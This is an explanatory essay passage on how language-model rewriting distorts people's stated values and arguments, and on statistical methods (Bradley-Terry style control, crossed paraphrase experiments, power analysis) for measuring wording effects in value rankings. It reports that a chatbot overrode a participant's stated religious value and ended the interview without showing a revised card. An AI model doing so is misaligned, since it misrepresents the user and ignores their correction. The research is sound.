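Even a small correction can reverse a text's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three smaller LLMs edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, although this no longer followed.

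Software that compares meanings may miss a mistake like this. On a common measure of similarity, van Nuenen's rewritten stories scored between 0.84 and 0.90 against their originals, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. He concluded that mostly the style had changed. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same software but compared the models' edits with the students' own revisions. The models moved the essays further, and mostly in the same direction. These results are compatible because a text can be far more similar to its original than to an unrelated text and still make a different claim.

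People therefore need to check the meaning, starting with the person who stated the value. Klingefjord and colleagues let participants keep editing their card until they were satisfied. But approval alone is a weak check. Röttger and colleagues told writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Yet readers of the AI versions rated the writers' opinions as more extreme by 4.5 points out of 100, and most writers had said they wouldn't want that.

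The writers may sometimes have been right. The researchers measured distortion by comparison with the impression each writer's own paragraph gave, so if a writer held strong opinions but expressed them weakly, a paragraph that conveyed them more accurately would count as distorted. Independent readers can judge whether two wordings give the same guidance, even though they can't tell what the writer meant.

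A suitable standard is the rule for merging duplicate cards, which requires both cards to direct attention to exactly the same things. Klingefjord and colleagues add that each card's writer should feel that the other card fully captures what they care about. If the cards direct attention to different things, both writers should regard the difference as a mistake to correct.

To apply this standard, a researcher could give each reader one of the two wordings and a new situation, such as a girl who has stopped practising the violin. Readers would say which facts they would look for if they followed that wording, such as whether she admires another player or how she feels after a concert. If the wordings have the same content, the two groups should choose each fact about equally often. The researcher should also test a third wording with a deliberate change of meaning, to check that readers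 notice it.

### Matching discipline with curiosity

For example, an editor could use these methods together on the discipline and curiosity cards. The editor would first list what people should attend to according to each card. "Examples" and "role models" overlap on the discipline card, so the editor could merge them, leaving three items on each card. The editor would then remove the titles, the images of fire and light, and the word "genuine".

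The summaries are harder to make equal. The curiosity card has a clause about ChatGPT also helping the user spark curiosity in others, which matters because the user is a parent and the homework is their son's. The discipline card is only about the user. Deleting the clause would weaken the curiosity card, but adding a similar one to the discipline card might attribute to its author a view they never expressed. Only that author can settle this; the table includes the addition on the assumption that they would accept it. It also shortens some of the original wording.

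| | Discipline, before | Discipline, after | Curiosity, before | Curiosity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Inspiring Discipline | K | Igniting Curiosity | M |
| Summary | Inspire and instil discipline | Help the user, and those around them, become more disciplined | Spark genuine curiosity in the user, and help them spark it in others | Help the user, and those around them, become more curious |
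| First item | Inspiring examples; role models | Examples and people the user could learn discipline from | Moments when the user's eyes light up | Moments when the user looks excited about a subject |
| Second item | Strategies for instilling discipline | Methods that help the user keep to a task | Signs of genuine curiosity | Signs that the user wants to find something out |
| Third item | A sense of achievement | Moments when the user feels proud of finishing something | Opportunities to guide the user towards their passions | Chances to guide the user towards their strongest interests |

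Each new summary has ten words and each item has nine. Each list also mentions one pleasant feeling, pride on one card and excitement on the other.

Some readers may still object to the changes because "passions" suggests something stronger than "strongest interests", and a person who believes in discipline may find pride too soft a reason for it. If either author rejects the new card, or independent readers choose different facts after reading it, the editor should restore some of the original wording and accept a less equal pair. The transition story would need the same edits because it also describes its narrator's eyes lighting up.

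### What participants lose

A matched pair may be fair to both values but sound like neither of the people who stated them. Abdulhai and colleagues found this with essays on whether money leads to happiness. People who relied heavily on a chatbot felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice than people without one did, though both groups were about equally satisfied with the result. The proportion of neutral essays was also 68.9% higher among the heavy users. However, they had chosen to rely on the chatbot, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with.

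Röttger and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction, towards more extreme opinions. This may be because their models always received the writer's opinion in some form, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for an essay may never tell it what they think. A values interview is more like Röttger and colleagues' task, so a card may be more likely to overstate a value than to understate it. Their models also made writers seem more hopeful and less angry, so a value that comes from anger at an injustice might turn into a pleasant hope for fairness.

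AI-written descriptions read more like a person's own writing when the model is given more of that person's words. On the 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100, AI versions differed from the writers' own paragraphs by an average of 10.2 points when the model was given only bullet points, and by 4.8 points when it rewrote the full paragraph. A tool could therefore ask participants to write a few sentences about their value, and have the model edit those instead of composing a card from the interview.

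Newer models may still weaken the reasoning in a person's story when they rewrite it. In van Nuenen's study, the rewritten stories had fewer words like "because", more abstract nouns, and more phrases such as "I now realize". This would be a particular problem if designers replaced invented transition stories with real ones and had a model tidy them up. The model could remove a person's reasons for changing and add the claim that they had learned something, when voters are supposed to judge whether they did.

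Unusual values may be distorted most when a language model writes the descriptions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that language models' summaries of public debates tend to under-represent minority positions. The participant behind the "Religious Adherence" card spoke of Jesus, the Bible and the life of the baby, but the card mentions none of them. It tells ChatGPT to help users adhere to "their religious beliefs", whatever these are. The participant objected that encouraging a Muslim to do so would violate the participant's own faith, but the chatbot ended the interview without showing a revised card. The model had replaced a claim about the one true faith with a more tolerant value that the participant rejected.

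Telling a model to preserve the writer's position may not stop it from exaggerating that position. When Röttger and colleagues tried this, the reduction in extremity was not statistically significant. They then had the models write several versions and used a program to choose the one closest to the writer's apparent position. This reduced the exaggeration by 55%, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's text fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. If a tool chooses cards for accuracy, fewer participants will therefore probably like them.

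Accuracy may also make votes fairer. In a later experiment with 7,996 readers, AI versions that stayed close to the original's impression were no more persuasive than the original, while those that distorted it most shifted readers' opinions by an extra 2.9 points. Part of this gap may arise because models distort weak writing most, and weak writing is easy to outperform. But if the pattern holds for values cards, a tool that stays close to what participants said would give their cards less of an undeserved advantage.

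## How can the effect of wording be measured and corrected?

Some differences in wording will remain however carefully designers match the cards, so they also need to know how much those differences affect votes. They can estimate this with a statistical model that scores the merit of a value separately from the style of its card.

### A model of one vote

Suppose people judge whether value a is wiser than value b. The model is:

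log(p / (1 − p)) = (m<sub>a</sub> − m<sub>b</sub>) + γ(s<sub>a</sub> − s<sub>b</sub>)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The probability that a randomly chosen voter judges a wiser than b |
| log(p / (1 − p)) | The log-odds of that judgment, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no" |
| m<sub>a</sub>, m<sub>b</sub> | The merit of each value |
| s<sub>a</sub>, s<sub>b</sub> | The style score of each card, such as its length or a rating of how polished it is |
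| γ (gamma) | How much one extra point of style adds to the log-odds |

Log-odds of 0 correspond to an even vote, 0.4 to about 60% support, and 2.2 to about 90%. If γ is 0.4, one extra point of style raises a value's support from 50% to 60%, but from 90% to only 93%. The model therefore fits the earlier finding that wording matters most when two values are close.

"Merit" here means the support a value would get if both cards had the same style, so it includes every other reason people have for their vote, good or bad. If voters favor a value because they grew up with it, that preference counts as merit in the model.

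Without the last term, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. Each competitor has one strength, and the difference between two strengths determines the odds that one beats the other. Since only differences matter, analysts fix one competitor's strength at an arbitrary number and measure the others from there. A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable, along with γ if the model includes it. To study several style covariates at once, analysts add a term with its own coefficient for each.

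### Style control in chatbot rankings

Public rankings of chatbots already use this model. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known site, people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, added four style covariates in August 2024: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases (*Does style matter?*, 2024).

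For each covariate, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (short chunks of text) therefore count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 count as very different. Before any further scaling, the lists on the discipline and curiosity cards, with 25 and 24 words, would differ by 0.02, and their summaries, with 6 and 18 words, would differ by 0.5.

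Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and the other three had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is customary, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time. Correcting for these effects moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place down to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th down to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th up to 10th.

The coefficients also depend on which covariates the analysts include. When they left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Similarly, if a values tool measured only vivid imagery, analysts could mistake an effect of length for an effect of imagery.

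The site later became a company called LMArena, now Arena, which has extended the method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. LMArena's open-source ranking code includes the extended model behind its style-controlled tables. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects on answers to web searches, and made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the default for that table. Votes on abortion and votes on homework might likewise need separate coefficients.

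Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a competing ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Some of the remaining comparisons were ties. The ranking also controls for which chatbot the user was already talking to. In May 2026 Arena added two similar corrections for comparisons that it inserts into ordinary conversations. One adjusts for the advantage of being the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage of coming from the same company as the chatbot that wrote the earlier replies.

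A values tool could use these last terms almost unchanged. The same card can appear on the left for some voters and on the right for others, and it can express the voter's own value or a stranger's, so the model can estimate the effects of position and ownership. But people may understand their own values better than strangers do, so adjusting for ownership could remove some of their knowledge along with their bias.

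### Why one card per value is not enough

The effect of style is harder to separate out in the moral graph than in chatbot comparisons. A chatbot writes thousands of answers, some long and some short, so researchers can compare its record when it is wordy with its record when it is brief. In the moral graph, people vote on a value only through its one canonical card, so they always see the value in the same style.

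Suppose 70% of voters judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and the curiosity card scores one point higher for style. The log-odds are 0.85, and the model can divide them in any of these ways:

| Assumed effect of style (γ) | Implied merit of curiosity minus merit of discipline | Predicted vote for curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 70% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 70% |
| 1.2 | −0.35 | 70% |

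All four rows fit the vote perfectly, including the last, in which discipline is the better value. More voters wouldn't help, and neither would votes against other values. The votes determine only the total m + γs for each value (measured against some reference value), so one can pick any γ and adjust the merits to match. Statisticians call such a model unidentified. Some software will print a coefficient anyway, but the choice of that coefficient would come from the software's built-in preference for small numbers rather than from the votes.

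Analysts could avoid the problem by assuming that style and merit are unrelated. They would check whether, across the 85 values, those with more polished cards tend to win more often, and attribute any trend to polish. But someone who has thought hard about a value may describe it more fully in the interview, and so get a card that is both better written and about a better value, in which case the trend would partly reflect merit.

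So at least some values need two or more wordings. If style has roughly the same effect on every value, the others need only one, because analysts can estimate γ from the reworded values and apply it to the rest.

### The crossed experiment

In the simplest design, researchers write each of two values in a plain and a polished wording, then randomly assign each rater to one of the four possible pairings. Each rater votes once and never sees the other wordings. The researchers also leave out the transition story or use a neutral one that repeats no phrases from either card.

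Here are invented results for 1,600 raters, with 400 in each pairing:

| | Plain discipline | Polished discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain curiosity | 63% choose curiosity (log-odds 0.53) | 55% choose curiosity (log-odds 0.20) |
| Polished curiosity | 73% choose curiosity (log-odds 0.99) | 66% choose curiosity (log-odds 0.66) |

Polish helps each value in half of the pairings, so averaging the four log-odds cancels its effect and leaves the difference in merit, (0.53 + 0.20 + 0.99 + 0.66) / 4 = 0.60. With equally polished cards, curiosity should win about 65% of the votes.

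The two mixed pairings give the effect of polish, γ. Polish favors curiosity in one pairing and discipline in the other, so the difference between their results is twice γ. Therefore γ = (0.99 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.55. In this example, the effect of polish is two thirds as large as the effect of the real difference between the values. A tool that happened to pair polished curiosity with plain discipline would have reported 73% support for curiosity, including the part that was due to polish.

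The other two cells, where both cards are polished or both are plain, can be used to check whether polish helps both values equally. If it does, curiosity should do equally well in both cells. The invented figures are 66% when both are polished and 63% when both are plain, a difference well within chance. A large difference would mean that polish helps one value more than the other, and perhaps that the polished wording brought out something the plain wording missed.

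The number γ isolates the effect of wording only if the paraphrases keep the same meaning. If the polished card for curiosity contains an extra idea, part of the 0.40 comes from that idea rather than the wording. Independent readers should therefore first confirm that both wordings give the same guidance.

### Many values and many paraphrases

Even with 1,600 raters, the comparison would show only that these particular polished cards beat these plain ones. The writer may have happened to find an especially good phrase for curiosity, and the result might differ with another writer or another value.

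In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for testing a few dozen words and treating the results as true of language in general, although their statistics accounted for differences between people but not between words. He called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny showed in 2012 that the same mistake was common in social psychology, where experimenters draw conclusions about faces or stories from a small set of examples, and that it can produce far more false positives than the usual 5%. The remedy is to treat the texts, like the raters, as a random sample from a larger population and include the variation between texts in the margin of error.

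The mistake could be serious with values cards. Suppose polish has no effect on average, but helps some values and hurts others, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds. A researcher who runs the experiment above with two randomly chosen values, and accounts only for variation between raters, will find a significant effect of polish about half the time. Polish really did help or hurt those two cards, but the researcher would be wrong to apply the result to all the others.

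Adding raters doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing only a few values. If the standard deviation between values is 0.3, this variation leaves a standard error of 0.3 / √2 = 0.21 with two values and 0.3 / √30, or about 0.05, with 30. Each value should also have several paraphrases, because with only one polished card, researchers can't tell whether the value responds well to polish or that card happens to be good.

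### How many raters?

Consider a simpler test, in which half of the raters see a plain card and half see a polished card, both against the same rival. If the plain card gets a share p<sub>1</sub> of the votes and the polished card p<sub>2</sub>, the number of raters needed in each half is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)²

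The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (its power).

| Support with the plain card | Support with the polished card | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | About 385 |
| 50% | 55% | About 1,560 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many raters. The experiments on mirrored sentences and on GPT-4's advice suggest that many effects of wording will be closer to 5 points than 10, so a convincing test of a single card needs over 3,000 people. Each arrow in the 2024 case study had at most about fifteen votes.

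Designers can reduce the number of raters they need by comparing the two mixed pairings, in which one value has polished wording and the other has plain wording. If polish moves an even vote from 50% to 60%, a value will get 60% of the vote in the pairing where it is polished and 40% in the pairing where it is plain. About 95 raters per group are enough to detect that difference.

Researchers can also pool votes across many pairs, because γ is the same in all of them. Suppose they repeated the case study with two wordings of every value and assigned the pairings at random. Of roughly 1,500 judgments, about 750 would come from mixed pairings. That would be enough to detect an average γ of roughly 0.2 if most votes were close, or 0.3 if most were lopsided. So a study no larger than the original could have measured a moderate effect of wording across the whole graph, though it couldn't have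 shown which individual arrows depended on wording.

### Bias grows with the crowd

Adding voters makes a result depend more on wording, as the framing example with 500 voters showed. The table lists how often the better-worded of two equally good values wins a majority.

| Number of voters | When wording adds 0.2 to the log-odds | When wording adds 0.4 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
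| 11 | 63% | 75% |
| 101 | 84% | 98% |
| 501 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Wording can also make a value lose to a somewhat worse one. Suppose the plainly worded value has a merit advantage of 0.3, which would give it 57% of the votes with equal wording, and its rival has a style advantage of 0.4. The better value then gets 47.5% of the votes. Its chance of winning falls from 43% with 11 voters to 31% with 101 and 6% with 1,001.

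Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician, observed that a larger majority is more reliable if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong. For a values tool, the dividing line between these cases is where the merit gap equals the style gap multiplied by γ, and extra voters help only when the merit gap is larger than that.

Klingefjord and colleagues want their graph to be "scalable", meaning that it yields wiser values as more people take part. They offer some evidence from the abortion scenario, where "Informed Autonomy" rose in the ranking as votes came in. It could have risen because the value is wiser or because its card is better worded. A crossed experiment on that one card would be a good first step toward separating these explanations.

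### One flipped arrow

A single wrong result can also spread through the ranking. Suppose the homework scenario has the values discipline, obedience and curiosity. Voters judge curiosity wiser than discipline by 9 votes to 6 and wiser than obedience by 12 to 3, so both arrows lead to curiosity. Nobody compares discipline with obedience.

PageRank scores each value by the share of time an imaginary reader would spend there while moving around the graph. In the usual version, the reader follows an arrow 85% of the time and jumps to a random value the other 15%. If no arrow leads away from a value, the reader always jumps.

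Suppose a more attractive wording of the discipline card changes two voters' minds. Discipline then beats curiosity by 8 to 7, and the arrow between them reverses.

| Value | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Discipline | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Obedience | 0.21 | 0.18 |

After the change, each value gets 0.184 from random jumps, which is obedience's whole score. Curiosity also gets 85% of obedience's score, which brings it to 0.34, and discipline gets 85% of curiosity's, which brings it to 0.47. This moves discipline from joint last to first. Nearly half of what discipline gets from curiosity comes from obedience, though nobody compared discipline with obedience.

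PageRank exaggerates the change because a vote of 8 to 7 produces the same arrow as a vote of 15 to 0. With the same votes, the Bradley-Terry model would move discipline from 0.41 below curiosity to 0.13 above it, with a standard error of about 0.5, so readers would call the result a tie. The software in *Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica* (2024) computes both kinds of score from the same comparisons, so designers could easily check whether a winner depends on the method.

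The Bradley-Terry model shouldn't simply replace PageRank, because it puts every value on one scale, whereas the moral graph allows two values to be good in different ways with no arrow between them. The model is better suited to measuring the effect of wording and finding fragile arrows.

To correct an arrow, designers subtract the style effect from the observed log-odds. If discipline's new card is one point more polished than curiosity's and γ is 0.4, discipline's narrow win becomes 0.13 − 0.40 = −0.27, or about 43% support, and the arrow turns back towards curiosity. With fifteen votes, both directions are very uncertain, so holding the vote again with equally polished cards would be better than relying on the formula.

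### What a correction can take away

Subtracting the effect of a covariate is fair only if the covariate is purely a matter of presentation. LMSYS acknowledges that length might accompany quality. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer, and may be better because of the steps. LMSYS analysed whatever answers the chatbots happened to give, so it named randomised trials as the next step.

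Scale AI found a clear example of the problem. Versions of Anthropic's Claude that spend extra time reasoning before they answer did better than the ordinary versions on difficult questions, but they are also slower. When the researchers controlled for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 2nd place to 7th. Users seem to like a short wait, perhaps because it suggests careful thought, and it is reasonable to correct for that. But the wait is also a by-product of the reasoning that helps with difficult questions, so the correction may penalise the chatbot for something useful.

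Length and specificity pose the same problem for values cards. Suppose each extra item on a card adds 0.4 to the log-odds, 0.3 from the advice in the item and 0.1 because a longer list looks more impressive. A regression across different values would estimate the full 0.4, and a tool that subtracted all of it would make detailed values look worse than voters think they are. The tool should subtract only the 0.1, which an experiment could measure by splitting one item into two without adding any advice.

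Designers should therefore estimate their coefficients from paraphrase pairs and correct only for features that differ within those pairs. They shouldn't correct for specificity, since more specific guidance is usually different guidance. A coefficient for polish may not apply to vivid imagery or emotional tone, so each would need its own set of paraphrases.

When LMSYS introduced style control, it showed the adjusted ranking next to the original. A values tool could do the same and mark every arrow whose direction depends on the adjustment. Readers who distrust the adjustment could then read the two cards and judge whether the winner gives better advice or is only better written.
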